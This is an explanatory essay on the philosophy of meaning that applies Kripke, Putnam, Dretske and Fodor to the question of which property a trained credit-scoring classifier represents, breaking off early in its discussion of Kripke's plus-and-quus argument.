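# Which property does a trained classifier represent? Kripke's theories of meaning applied to machine learning

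## What a classifier is, and what it means to ask which property it represents

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, often with a probability. A hospital may use one to sort scans into malignant and benign, and a bank may use one to sort loan applicants into high risk and low risk. Many classifiers are neural networks, and nobody writes down the rule a neural network uses to sort. Engineers instead adjust the network until its outputs match a large set of examples that people have already sorted. Examples in the same category usually share many properties, which raises a question in the philosophy of language about which of those properties the output "high risk" represents, and what makes it represent that one. Much of the discussion draws on work about names and rules by the American philosopher Saul Kripke (1940–2022).

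The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever approach the question in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024, first published 2021) through an invented mortgage applicant named Lucie. A bank turns Lucie down because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550, which is too low for a loan. Lucie asks what the number means, and the bank replies that it is an assessment of her creditworthiness. She then asks what makes it an assessment of creditworthiness, when it is only a number at the end of a very long calculation. The bank can tell her how its engineers built the network, from 10 layers of 128 artificial neurons, and how they trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. All of this may be accurate, and Lucie may still not see how it answers her question.

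### How training works

SmartCredit uses supervised learning, which means it learns from examples with the answers attached. The network receives each applicant as a list of numbers, such as income, the share of available credit in use and the count of missed payments. Each old case also has a label, which is the category (or, for SmartCredit, the score) that a person has given it. In *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, Peyré (2025) writes the training data as pairs of data x and label y, and describes the aim as a function that takes each x to something close to its y. The network is that function. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, passes the total through a fixed curve and sends the result to the next layer. Peyré points out that without the curve, the network could compute only a linear function, however many layers it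 had.

At the start, the weights are arbitrary, and so are the outputs. The loss is a formula that turns the gap between output and label into a penalty. Suppose a toy network has a single weight, 0.3, and its output is the weight times the input. For an old case with input 2 and label 1, the output is 0.6, the gap is 0.4, and the usual squared penalty is 0.16. The slope of the penalty with respect to the weight is −1.6, so a slightly larger weight would reduce the penalty. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, moves the weight in the opposite direction to the slope, by a small multiple of the slope's size. If that multiple is a tenth, the weight rises by 0.16 to 0.46. On the same case, the output is now 0.92 and the penalty is 0.0064.

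Training a real network means doing this for every weight at once, repeatedly, on random batches of cases. Engineers then compare the network's outputs with the labels on cases that weren't used in training, as Google's introduction for programmers, *Supervised Learning*, explains. If the outputs match the labels well enough, engineers use the network on new, unlabeled cases.

The training procedure does not use creditworthiness. The penalty depends only on the numbers in the list and in the labels, so every weight would come out the same if the engineers renamed the category "high risk" as "likes jazz". The labels in Lucie's story also record what human assessors thought of the applicants, rather than whether the applicants went on to pay their debts.

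### Accuracy, causes and aboutness

People who wonder whether to trust a classifier may be asking how often its outputs are right, which features of the input cause them, or which property they represent. These questions are easy to confuse.

Accuracy is the simplest to measure. If the bank holds back 1,000 old cases and the network's output matches the label in 940 of them, its accuracy is 94 per cent. That figure measures how often the output agrees with the labels on cases much like the old ones.

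A large field of research studies what causes a classifier's outputs, and the law makes this work more urgent. In the United States, a creditor who refuses someone a loan must send a notice giving the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to generate these notices with programs that calculate how much each feature contributed. A typical result, in an example from *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), is that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards a rejection.

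Even within this field, the measures conflict. One test of an explanation keeps only the features that the explanation lists and checks that the output stays the same. Another deletes those features and checks that the output changes. Suppose Lucie has borrowed heavily and missed payments, and either alone would lower her score to 550. An explanation that lists only the borrowing passes the first test, because the borrowing alone keeps her score at 550, but it fails the second, because the missed payments still keep it there once the borrowing is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and they think the choice between tests must depend on what the explanation is for.

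However that choice is made, the result shows how the network's output depends on its input but leaves open what the output is about. Age may have contributed 40 per cent to a number that measures the risk of default, or to one that measures what assessors tend to think of people of 55. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) comes a little closer to answering that. It distinguishes what a characteristic contributes to the score from how much it adds to a lender's information about default once the rest of the record is known. But the researchers chose to compare the score with default, which does not show that the score was about default to begin with.

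Suppose human assessors distrust freelancers and score them low. Lucie is a freelancer with savings and steady clients, and she is very unlikely to default. SmartCredit's output for her is "high risk". (Cappelen and Dever also switch from the score to this simpler output later in their argument.) If the output is about the chance of default, it is wrong. If it is about how a human assessor would judge the applicant, it is correct, and the bank made the mistake of treating a prediction about assessors as a prediction about Lucie. The input, weights and output are the same on both readings, so we can't say whether SmartCredit is wrong until something determines which property its output is about.

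Similarly, applying the word "blue" to a ripe tomato is a mistake only because "blue" means blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), most philosophers accept at least that whatever gives an expression its meaning must also determine which uses of it are correct. Cappelen and Dever make the corresponding point about outputs, which can be true or false only if they are about something. Of software that would judge guilt, they ask, "Is guilt really what the software is tracking?" A court that could not answer would have trouble looking for the software's errors, because it would not know what to check the outputs against.

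Defining an error as a mismatch with the label works for scoring a test set, but assessors sometimes mislabel a case. An engineer who discovers this corrects the label and doesn't blame the network. That makes sense only if some further fact determines whether the label and the output are correct. The definition also doesn't cover Lucie's application, which is new and has no label.

Alfred, a sceptical character in Cappelen and Dever who has little patience for philosophers, gives a more dismissive reply. He says that the network produces 550, people at the bank read it as "high risk of default", and there is nothing more to explain. Alfred may be right that the bank's reading matters. But if that reading makes the number mean high risk of default, then he has a theory of where the meaning comes from, and the theory needs a defence. If the bank could not make 550 mean that Lucie is likely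 to catch influenza just by reading it that way, then something besides the reading helps fix the meaning.

### Semantics and metasemantics

Philosophers of language would call one of Lucie's questions semantic and the other metasemantic. Semantics studies what expressions mean, while metasemantics studies what makes a word, thought or output mean what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates the difference with an anthropologist who studies the table manners of a distant community. The anthropologist can describe which acts at table count as polite or rude, or ask what about these people makes them subject to those manners rather than others. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, and the philosopher David Lewis warned in 1970 that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics".

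The bank made a semantic claim when it said, "The score of 550 means that Lucie is a poor credit risk." Lucie then asked what makes the score mean that, which is a metasemantic question, and the bank answered by describing the engineering. In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever argue that the metasemantic question remains even when a system prints its output in English. If a system prints "Lucie is high risk", the familiar words might have a different content, and it takes a contested metasemantic argument to show that the sentence means what it would mean from a loan officer. The jazz example supports the same conclusion, because the English words are on the screen only because somebody chose them to name a category, and training would have run just as well without them.

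### Looking inside the program, and looking outside it

We can look for an answer inside the program, and with some programs this works. Cappelen and Dever contrast SmartCredit with a short program that tests whether a number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. The code can be a few lines long. It divides the number by 2, 3, 4 and so on, answers "no" if any division leaves no remainder, and otherwise answers "yes". In their example, 5009, the search can stop at 70 because 71 times 71 exceeds 5009, and it finds no divisor. Anyone who can read the code can see why "yes" is about being prime, since the steps are more or less the definition of a prime number written as instructions.

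SmartCredit has no such lines. If every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, ten layers of 128 neurons have 147,456 weights between them, not counting the weights on the inputs. The weights are decimal numbers, and every neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies the same nonlinear function. No step is labelled "chance of default" or "what an assessor would think". Lucie could follow the whole calculation by hand, from her application form to the 550, and know exactly how the number arose without knowing why it concerns her creditworthiness.

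Cappelen and Dever therefore look outside the network, which makes them externalists: they hold that meaning depends partly on history and surroundings, and not only on what is inside the speaker or system. In the same way, a patch of red skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, so two patches can match in every cell while only one of them is sunburn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* takes this comparison from the philosopher Donald Davidson and also describes a well-known case that Tyler Burge published in 1979. A man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, since arthritis is a disease of the joints, and he would accept a doctor's correction. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and personal history, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes his. There, Burge argued, the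 man's belief is true and is about a different condition, even though nothing inside him has changed.

Tim Crane rejected this verdict in 1991, objecting that the man is disposed to use the word in the same way in both communities, so there is no reason to credit him with two different concepts. Crane thinks the man has the wider concept all along, and that his belief that his thigh is affected was never a mistake about arthritis. A similar disagreement can arise over SmartCredit. Someone who sides with Crane will base the network's meaning on how it is disposed to sort applicants, including kinds of applicant it has never processed. An externalist will also consider who labelled the old cases, what those cases had in common, and perhaps what the bank does with the score. The facts about training that the bank recited to Lucie may therefore be relevant for the externalist after all, though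 the bank did not explain why.

Two separate arguments of Kripke's apply to this question. In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, Kripke held that a name refers to the thing to which someone first attached it, because later uses trace back to that first naming through a causal chain. Descriptions in the speaker's head do not determine the reference, as Jubien explains in *Identity, proper names and possible worlds* (1998). Cappelen and Dever adapt this view into an externalist account of classifiers when they propose that training anchors an output to a property. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke set out a sceptical argument that no fact about a person settles which rule they were following when several rules fit everything they have done so far. This argument provides a test for any account of what a classifier's output means, including Cappelen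 and Dever's.

Their bibliography lists only *Naming and Necessity*. Other writers brought the rule-following argument to neural networks, and they had good reason to think it carries over. Paul Boghossian observed in 1990 that the argument doesn't rely on facts specific to minds, so it applies to anything that arguably has content. Kripke himself considered and rejected the suggestion that a person means addition by "plus" because the person is, in effect, a machine whose operations embody addition. If he was right, even the prime-testing program is less simple than it looks.

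## Meaning fixed by samples: Kripke, Putnam, Dretske and Fodor, 1970 to 1990

Before Kripke's lectures, most philosophers thought that a name refers to whatever fits a description its users have in mind. On this view, "Gödel" refers to the person who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, because that is what people who use the name believe about him. Kripke replied that most people know too little about the things they name, and get too much wrong, for their descriptions to pick those things out. Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, calls this the argument from ignorance and error and thinks few arguments in philosophy come closer to settling a question.

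### Names

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke argues that the description a speaker associates with a name does not fix what the name refers to. Someone who has picked up the name "Feynman" in conversation may know only that Feynman is a physicist, which is equally true of Murray Gell-Mann, but the speaker is still talking about Feynman. Other people believe that Giuseppe Peano discovered the axioms for the natural numbers that bear his name. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first. If the description fixed the reference, people who say "Peano discovered those axioms" would be talking about Dedekind without knowing it, and they would be right. They are wrong because they are talking about Peano.

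Kripke also made up a story in which Gödel stole his famous proof from a man called Schmidt. People who know nothing else about Gödel would still be referring to Gödel, not Schmidt, when they used the name. Devitt regrets that critics have concentrated on this story, because the argument doesn't need it when anyone can think of dozens of cases like Feynman's.

People credit Gödel with the proof by saying that Gödel proved it, so the name "Gödel" must already refer to someone before they can credit him. A defender of descriptions therefore can't explain the name's reference as "the man whom most people credit with the proof", because if everybody relied on everybody else in this way, the name would never come to refer to anyone.

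Kripke's own account starts with what he calls a baptism. Parents name a baby, or an astronomer points at a star and names it Alpha Centauri. A description can also fix what a name refers to. Urbain Le Verrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet disturbing the orbits of some others. People who were present then use the name with people who weren't, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who picks up the name "Feynman" this way refers to Feynman because the chain of speakers leads back to him, whatever they believe about him.

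A speaker who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If Kripke had heard of Napoleon and given the name to his pet aardvark, he would not have met this condition. The aardvark's name would have a historical connection to the emperor but would not refer to him. Devitt points out that John Searle and others have misread the condition as requiring speakers to intend to follow their source every time they use the name. Kripke requires the intention only when they learn it. Speakers can later forget or misremember where they got the name. Suppose a man learned "Cicero" from people who were discussing the Roman orator, but now thinks he learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. He still refers to the orator, because the actual chain leads to the orator.

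Kripke said that he was offering a better picture than the description theory, not a finished theory. He took for granted that speakers intend to keep a name's reference, so he did not explain reference in terms of anything simpler. He also left open how pointing at something attaches a name to it. Devitt's answer is that the namer attends to the object, and the object causes what the namer perceives. He calls this a grounding, and he doesn't assume that Kripke would accept it.

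### Gold, tigers and water

Kripke thought that words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger", work much as names do. He asks us to imagine that gold is really blue and has always looked yellow because of a trick of the atmosphere around gold mines. If scientists discovered this, the newspapers would announce that gold was blue, not that there was no gold. Iron pyrites, however, looks like gold but isn't gold. Similarly, an animal that looked exactly like a tiger but turned out to be a reptile would not be a tiger. People use appearance to find samples of a kind, but whether something belongs to the kind depends on whether it has the same underlying nature as the samples. For gold, that nature is having atomic number 79, which nobody knew for most of the time people have talked about gold.

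To show how a kind could get its name, Kripke imagines a baptism that he admits is rather artificial. Somebody defines gold as the substance found in the items over there, or at least in "almost all of them". Suppose the items are 100 nuggets, of which 97 are gold and three are pyrites. On Kripke's account, "gold" refers to the substance in the 97, and the other three were never gold, even though the namer took them for gold. This is relevant to anyone with a set of loan files in which assessors have mislabelled a few applicants.

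Kripke thinks that if the pile is half gold and half pyrites, people might decide that there are two kinds of gold, or they might drop the word. He sets no threshold between a few bad samples and too many. He also notes that people use rough marks to identify new members of a kind, and that some of these marks may turn out to be peculiarities of the original sample. If the first nuggets all came from one river and were smooth, a prospector might wrongly reject a jagged one. The word would still apply to the jagged nugget, so the prospector's way of sorting would differ from what the word means.

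Hilary Putnam reached similar conclusions independently. *Meaning and Reference* (Putnam, 1973) describes an imaginary planet called Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but a compound with a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. In ordinary conditions, nobody can tell the two liquids apart. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, an Earthling called Oscar and his duplicate on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts and sensations when they said "water". But Oscar's word referred to H₂O and his duplicate's word referred to XYZ, because those were the liquids around them. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

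Putnam's account includes something like Kripke's "almost all". When Putnam points at a glass and says that this liquid is called water, he assumes that it is the same liquid as most of the stuff he and his neighbours call water. If the glass turns out to contain gin, he doesn't want anyone to accept the definition. The community's other uses of the word correct for a bad sample, as the rest of the pile corrects for a bad nugget in Kripke's baptism.

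Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on other people who could tell the two apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. It means that a speaker can use a word correctly without being able to tell which things it applies to.

In a longer essay of 1975, Putnam argued that two samples are the same liquid if both are liquids and they agree in their important physical properties. He added that which properties are important depends on our interests. Usually what a thing is made of matters, but "water" may mean pure H₂O in one conversation and the liquid in Lake Michigan, including its impurities, in another. So even when we have a sample, the boundaries of the kind may depend partly on what people care about.

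Some samples also have no single hidden nature. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different chemistry but the same look and feel. Some diseases, such as tuberculosis, turn out to have a common cause, while in others the patients share only a cluster of symptoms. Putnam thought the superficial features determine what a word applies to when the samples have no hidden nature or too many.

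This matters for Lucie, the applicant whom SmartCredit turned down. People default on loans because they lose their jobs, fall ill, gamble or never meant to pay. Defaulters probably share no underlying nature, like patients who have the same symptoms but different diseases. Kripke applied his account to natural kinds and natural phenomena, and he allowed that words such as "foolish" and "fat" might express properties. "High risk" looks more like "fat" than like a natural-kind term such as "gold". Putnam went further, holding that his account covered most nouns, including "pencil" and "chair". Anyone who wants to use a sample to fix the meaning of "high risk" needs something like Putnam's broader account, and can't assume that a hidden nature will separate the real cases from the lookalikes.

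### The qua problem

The theory has a difficulty even with natural kinds such as gold and tigers. Suppose someone points at an echidna, a spiny egg-laying mammal, and gives its kind a name. The animal is an echidna, but it is also a monotreme (a member of the order that includes the platypus), a mammal and a vertebrate. All of these are natural kinds, and the pointing is the same whichever one the speaker has in mind. The theory therefore needs to explain what makes the new word refer to echidnas and not to mammals. Kim Sterelny raised this problem in 1983, and the textbook he wrote with Devitt made it well known as the qua problem, from the Latin word for "as", because the speaker names the animal as an echidna or as a mammal.

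The same difficulty affects proper names. People named the whole Moon, though for most of history they had seen only one side of it. Kripke knew a version of this problem from Peter Geach, who held that pointing at Nixon could equally be pointing at his nose, so the namer has to say "that man". In a footnote, Kripke declined to take a position on this, but observed that whatever category the namer uses might be wrong. For example, Lot might have named his guests believing they were men, when they were angels.

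Kripke may have assumed that natural kinds do not overlap, which would make the problem look smaller. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that his remarks about samples imply this. If kinds did not overlap, a sample could contain two kinds only if some of its members belonged to one and the rest to the other, as with the nuggets and the pyrites. But a pile made up entirely of echidnas is also made up entirely of mammals. The "almost all" clause doesn't help here because the pile contains no bad samples.

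Devitt and Sterelny answered that what a name refers to depends partly on how the namer thinks of the thing being named. The namer thinks of the animal under some description, such as "that species of animal", which rules out its order, its colour and its left ear. The description doesn't have to pick out echidnas by itself, because the namer is also looking at one. Philosophers call this a hybrid theory because it combines causal contact with a description. It also explains why some names fail. The people who introduced the word "witch" were in contact with real women, but no woman fitted the description, so the word refers to nobody.

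The hybrid theory brings back descriptions, so it again faces the argument from ignorance and error. Kripke thought that if the animals we call cats turned out to be demons, we would say that cats were demons. On the hybrid theory, if the first person to use "cat" was naming a species of animal, we would have to say that there had never been any cats. Reinikainen (2024) argues in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* that the theory also threatens a regress. If "cat" got its meaning with help from "species of animal", then "species of animal" must have got its meaning first, presumably with help from some further description, and it is hard to see where this would stop. The theory also seems to get the order of learning backwards, since children learn "dog" before "animal".

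Relying on a description creates a larger problem for anyone who hoped to explain meaning entirely in terms of causes. A description in the namer's head has a meaning of its own, so a theory that relies on one explains the meaning of a word through the meaning of a thought. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, notes that some supporters of the hybrid theory have accepted it reluctantly for these reasons.

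In 2023, Max Deutsch tried to avoid the drawback by arguing that causation already determines which property a word picks out. If hot acid breaks a glass beaker, the heat causes the break, not the acidity, and nobody finds this mysterious. Likewise, when Adam sees an elephant and says "I dub this an 'elephant'", he is caused to speak by the animal's being an elephant, not by its being loud, so the word refers to elephants.

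Papic objects that a breakage can have many causes, whereas a word needs one meaning. She uses the standard test, on which a property is causally relevant if the effect would not have happened without it. Heat passes the test for the beaker, but so does the thickness of the glass. Adam would not have spoken if the elephant had been microscopic or on the other side of the world, so its size and location pass too, but "elephant" doesn't mean a large thing near Adam. He might also have decided that morning to call the next animal he met an "elephant". He would then have given a mouse the same name, so being an elephant would fail the test. Adam also would not have named anything without intending to, so Deutsch's account would have to count his intention among the causes. Papic asks why the content of that intention shouldn't then settle what the word means.

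Reinikainen's more selective proposal is that a word attaches to the one property that explains a thing's other features, even if the speaker doesn't know what that property is. Many features of a cat have a common explanation in its genes and ancestry. Being a cat explains why the animal has whiskers, hunts and looks appealing, but none of these explains why it is a cat. Being a mammal doesn't explain all of these features. The proposal rules out the size and location of Adam's elephant, which explain very little about it. It less clearly picks out the right level of generality, since being a Siamese explains everything about a Siamese cat that being a cat explains, and its colouring as well.

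Reinikainen defends the proposal only for observable natural kinds such as cats and gold, and it would be hard to extend to borrowers. If defaulters have no single property that explains the rest of what they have in common, "high risk" has nothing to refer to in this way. The hybrid theory is easier to apply, because a bank's staff can have a description in mind when they sort the files. But then we need to know whose description counts, and whether a network trained on the files inherits it.

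### Horses, cows and the learning period

Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor wanted to explain the content of thoughts themselves, so they could not rely on what anyone had in mind. They hoped to show how a physical brain state could be about horses without assuming that some other state was already about something. Their work is closer to the case of a neural network than Kripke's is, because a network also starts with states that are about nothing.

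The simplest theory of this sort is the one Fodor called the crude causal theory. As Robert Cummins explains in *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor, this theory holds that a mental symbol expresses the property that reliably causes it to occur. If horses reliably cause a mental state H, then H means horse.

Things other than horses also cause H. On a dark night, a cow across a field causes H in a person who takes it for a horse. This should count as a mistake, because H means horse. But cows on dark nights cause H just as reliably as horses do, so the crude theory implies that H means "horse, or cow on a dark night" and that the person's thought is true. The same reasoning would turn every mistake into a correct use of a wider concept. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the wider concept is a disjunction, of the form "F or G".

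A theory that doesn't solve the disjunction problem can't account for error. In *Naturalizing Meaning*, Rønning (2008) calls the underlying idea the robustness of meaning, which is that the concept of a cat means what it does regardless of what brings it to mind. A smell, a joke or a dog seen in poor light can make someone think of cats without becoming part of what the thought is about.

Dretske offered a solution in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He began with a strict notion of information, on which a state carries the information that something is a horse only if the probability that there is a horse, given the state, is 1. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, writes this condition as P(F|N) = 1, where N is the state and F is what it indicates. The condition fails over a whole lifetime because things other than horses also cause H. Dretske therefore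 applied it only to the period in which the person learns the concept.

Suppose a teacher shows a child 200 animals in good light, and the child enters state H on seeing each horse but none of the other animals. During these lessons, the probability of a horse given H is 1, so H acquires the content horse. After the lessons, the child sees a cow in the dark, and the cow causes H. The child is now wrong, because the lessons fixed the content of H and the cow doesn't change it.

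Dretske's account resembles supervised learning, so most of Fodor's objections to it have counterparts for classifiers, though some are weaker.

One of Fodor's objections in *Psychosemantics* (1987) is that no principled line separates learning a concept from using it later. People go on correcting one another and themselves, and how they use a concept today helps to shape how they use it tomorrow. Suppose a child's lessons about horses end on Friday. A cow that triggers the child's concept on Thursday is then part of what the concept means, while applying the concept to the same cow on Saturday is a mistake, and nothing about the child explains the difference. Buckner supports this objection with research on expertise, which shows that people get better at recognising things over decades.

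A classifier's learning period often has a clear end. SmartCredit's weights, for example, stay fixed once the bank starts to use it. This greatly weakens the objection, but it doesn't explain why the property that the output tracked during training should be the one it represents afterwards.

Fodor's other objection is more serious, and it applies even if the line is perfectly sharp. He argued that it matters what would have happened if other animals had appeared during the lessons, as well as which ones did. Because of the teacher's choice of animals, or luck, no cow crossed the field at night while the child was learning. If one had, it would have caused H then for the same reason that it caused H later. So the child acquired a correlation between H and "horse, or cow on a dark night". H is therefore correct when the cow appears, even though the learning period was supposed to make it possible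 for H to be an error in such cases.

Dretske could not easily reply that only the actual lessons count. As Buckner points out, Dretske's strict notion of indication may even require a link guaranteed by the laws of nature, which would cover possible cases as well as actual ones. A state that would also have occurred in front of a cow in the dark was never a perfect sign of a horse, even if no such cow appeared during the lessons.

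A more promising answer appeals to the teacher's corrections, but it assumes the kind of mental content that Dretske had set out to explain. If a cow had turned up and the child had said "horse", the teacher would have said "no", and the child would have learned to look more carefully in the dark. On this view, the lessons were about horses all along because the teacher would have rejected anything else. But the teacher would have rejected cows because the teacher was already thinking about horses, and the answer doesn't explain what makes those thoughts about horses.

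A bank doesn't have this problem, because nobody denies that its assessors have thoughts about risk. The answer may still not give Lucie what she wants. Suppose again that the assessors distrust freelancers and that SmartCredit rates Lucie as high risk, but that the old files included no freelancers. If her file had been in the training set, an assessor would have labelled it "high risk" too, and the training would have rewarded the output that Lucie regards as a mistake. If the output's meaning depends on how an assessor would have labelled the file, SmartCredit is about what assessors would think, and it is right about Lucie. If the assessors would have caught the mistake, the same test implies that SmartCredit is wrong about her.

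### What learning selects a state for

Dretske revised his theory in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Learning still fixes content, but a perfect correlation is no longer essential. A state's content depends on why learning gave it its function.

Buckner illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to catch flies. A fly passes, a state occurs in the bird's brain, and the bird pecks. Dretske called the state the triggering cause of the peck. The state is connected to pecking, rather than to singing or to nothing, because the bird got food when it pecked in that state in the past, and the reward strengthened the connection. Dretske called this the structuring cause. In his terms, learning recruits the state to control pecking because of what the state indicates, and the state thereby acquires the function of indicating that thing.

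A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, but it is failing to perform it. Likewise, a state whose function is to indicate flies fails when a speck of soot causes it. This explains error better than the earlier account because it allows for some mistakes during learning, when the bird may well peck at soot while still being rewarded for catching flies.

Dretske's account is less good at choosing between the things that the state indicated. Suppose that, of the first 100 specks the bird pecks at, 95 are flies, two are edible beetles and three are bits of soot. The state indicates a small dark moving speck every time, food 97 times and a fly 95 times. All three properties correlate with the reward to some degree, and reinforcement depends only on such correlations, so it is unclear whether learning recruited the state because it indicates flies, food or specks. Buckner argues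 that Dretske faces a dilemma. If he requires a perfect correlation, the content is definite, but it is "speck", and pecking at the soot was not a mistake. If he accepts a weaker correlation, pecking at the soot can be a mistake, but nothing decides between "fly" and "food".

This is the qua problem again, except that the question is now which of a fly's properties a brain state represents, rather than which of an echidna's kinds a word refers to. The revision helps no more with SmartCredit. If assessors were mostly good judges of risk, the weights that training strengthened indicated both the risk of default and the assessors' opinion, so saying that training selected them for what they indicated does not settle which of the two they represent.

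### Fodor's alternative

Fodor's own theory, developed between 1987 and 1990, doesn't rely on a history of learning. In the horse and cow case, cows cause H only because people mistake them for horses, whereas horses cause H without being mistaken for cows. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and he tested for it by imagining that one of the two causal links was broken. If horses stopped causing H, cows in the dark would stop too, since there would no longer be anything to mistake them for. If cows stopped causing H, perhaps because the person had bought a torch, horses would still cause it. So H means horse, because the cow link depends on the horse link, but not the reverse.

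This is a neat solution to the disjunction problem, and it makes use of the counterfactuals that were awkward for Dretske. But why does the cow link depend on the horse link? Fodor can't give the natural answer, that H means horse and so people use it for cows only by mistake, because the dependence is supposed to explain what H means. He has to treat the dependence as a basic fact about what causes what, and it is not obvious that we could establish such facts without already knowing what people mean.

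Putnam's example also raises a problem for Fodor's theory. An Earthling who visited Twin Earth in 1750 would have called XYZ "water" as readily as H₂O, and neither the word's link to XYZ nor its link to H₂O seems to depend on the other. Fodor replied in 1990 that people intend "water" to apply only to the same kind of stuff as the samples around them. They would then use the word for XYZ only if they mistook it for H₂O, which restores the asymmetry. The reply seems right about how people use the word, but it relies on an intention, which the theory was meant to avoid.

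In *Thoughts Without Masters*, Greenberg (2010) rejects an assumption he finds in most leading theories of content, including Fodor's, which he examines at length. The assumption is that having a concept means being disposed to do something well, such as sorting things correctly. Greenberg argues that people often have thoughts involving concepts that nobody has yet mastered. In his view, the standard a thinker is answerable to is what matters, even if the thinker cannot meet it. This view allows more room for error than any theory based on dispositions, but it requires an explanation of what makes someone, or something, answerable to one standard rather than another.

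Asymmetric dependence would give an unwelcome result for SmartCredit if the old files had included freelancers and assessors had labelled them "high risk" whatever their finances. The network would then have learned to give that output both for people who are likely to default and for freelancers. If the engineers removed the link between the output and likely defaulters, freelancers would still get "high risk", because the network learned that from their own labels. Likely defaulters would also still get it if the engineers removed the link with freelancers. Neither link depends on the other, so under the theory, "high risk" isn't a mistake for a reliable freelancer, and the output seems to mean "likely to default, or a freelancer".

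### Later versions of the learning theory

Buckner keeps Dretske's link between learning and content, despite the objections to Dretske's own versions of it, but he ties content to future learning rather than past learning. On his view, a representation is about whatever the learner's own corrections tend, over time, to make it track better. A person who bites into a wax apple is surprised, and learns to check for wax. Since such corrections make the person's concept track apples better and exclude wax, the concept was about apples even when the person mistook wax for one. Fodor's first objection does not undermine this theory, because Buckner accepts that learning never ends and builds the theory on that. The misleading case is also a weaker objection, since content depends on how the learner would respond on discovering the error.

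The theory suits animals and people better than it suits a classifier with fixed weights. If a borrower whom SmartCredit rated as low risk defaults, nothing in the network changes. The bank may notice and correct the error, but the network plays no part in that correction. Buckner means his account for whole agents that can detect their own errors, and SmartCredit by itself is not one.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory is easier to apply to machines. Its background includes a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate has no past, so if content depends on a history of evolution or learning, its thoughts are about nothing, even though it behaves just like the original. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Shea accepts this for the first moments of the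 duplicate's life. Once it starts to interact with its surroundings and learn from success and failure, its states can acquire functions, and so content. These functions can come from learning or design and don't require evolution, so the theory can apply to neural networks.

Landau and Keren use this against a recent argument that large models are all coming to represent the same underlying reality. The evidence for that argument is that the internal states of different networks become more alike as the networks get bigger, in the sense that inputs which are similar for one network are similar for the other. Landau and Keren reply that this resemblance is a correlation, and correlation doesn't solve the disjunction problem. For example, two networks trained on the same assessors' labels might treat every applicant alike, but their agreement would not show whether either was about default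 or about the assessors' opinions.

They recommend looking also at what the rest of the system does with a state, which Shea's theory treats as part of what gives the state its content. SmartCredit's use may well suggest a different content than its training does. It was trained to agree with the assessors, but the bank uses its output to decide whom to lend to, and makes money when people repay. If the use of the output counts, there is some reason to say that the output is about default and that SmartCredit is wrong about Lucie, and more reason than if only the feedback that shaped the weights counts.

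## Kripke's rule-following argument, 1982, and the replies to it

The theories so far all assume that something settles what a word or a state is about. They differ on whether it is a first naming, a period of learning or the way the rest of a system uses the state. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, Kripke asked whether anything settles it. He found the argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, but warned that Wittgenstein might not have approved of how he put it. The argument doesn't depend on *Naming and Necessity* and, if anything, threatens the account of names in those lectures, which assumes that speakers can intend to use a name for the same thing as before.

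### Plus and quus

Jones has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. (Nobody has added numbers of every size, so for each person there is some number that would serve.) She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

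x quus y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but he questions what Jones meant by "plus". If she meant quus by it in the past, then 5 is the answer that fits what she meant, and she has just misunderstood herself. Kripke thinks it is obviously false that she meant quus. But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and the sceptic asks her what that fact is. He lets her assume that her memory is perfect and that she can inspect everything that ever went on in her mind.

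Her past answers are no help, since 20 + 30 is 50 on either reading. She may say that she was following instructions for adding two numbers, which were to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. But she has only counted heaps of limited size, so perhaps by "count" she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless somebody formed it from two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes the regress that follows, in which each instruction needs another to interpret it.

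Defining addition does not stop the regress. Addition can be defined by two laws: x + 0 = x, and x plus the number after y equals the number after x + y. These laws hold for all numbers, and they rule out quus. But Jones has applied the word "all" to only a limited number of cases, so the sceptic can reinterpret it as he reinterpreted "count".

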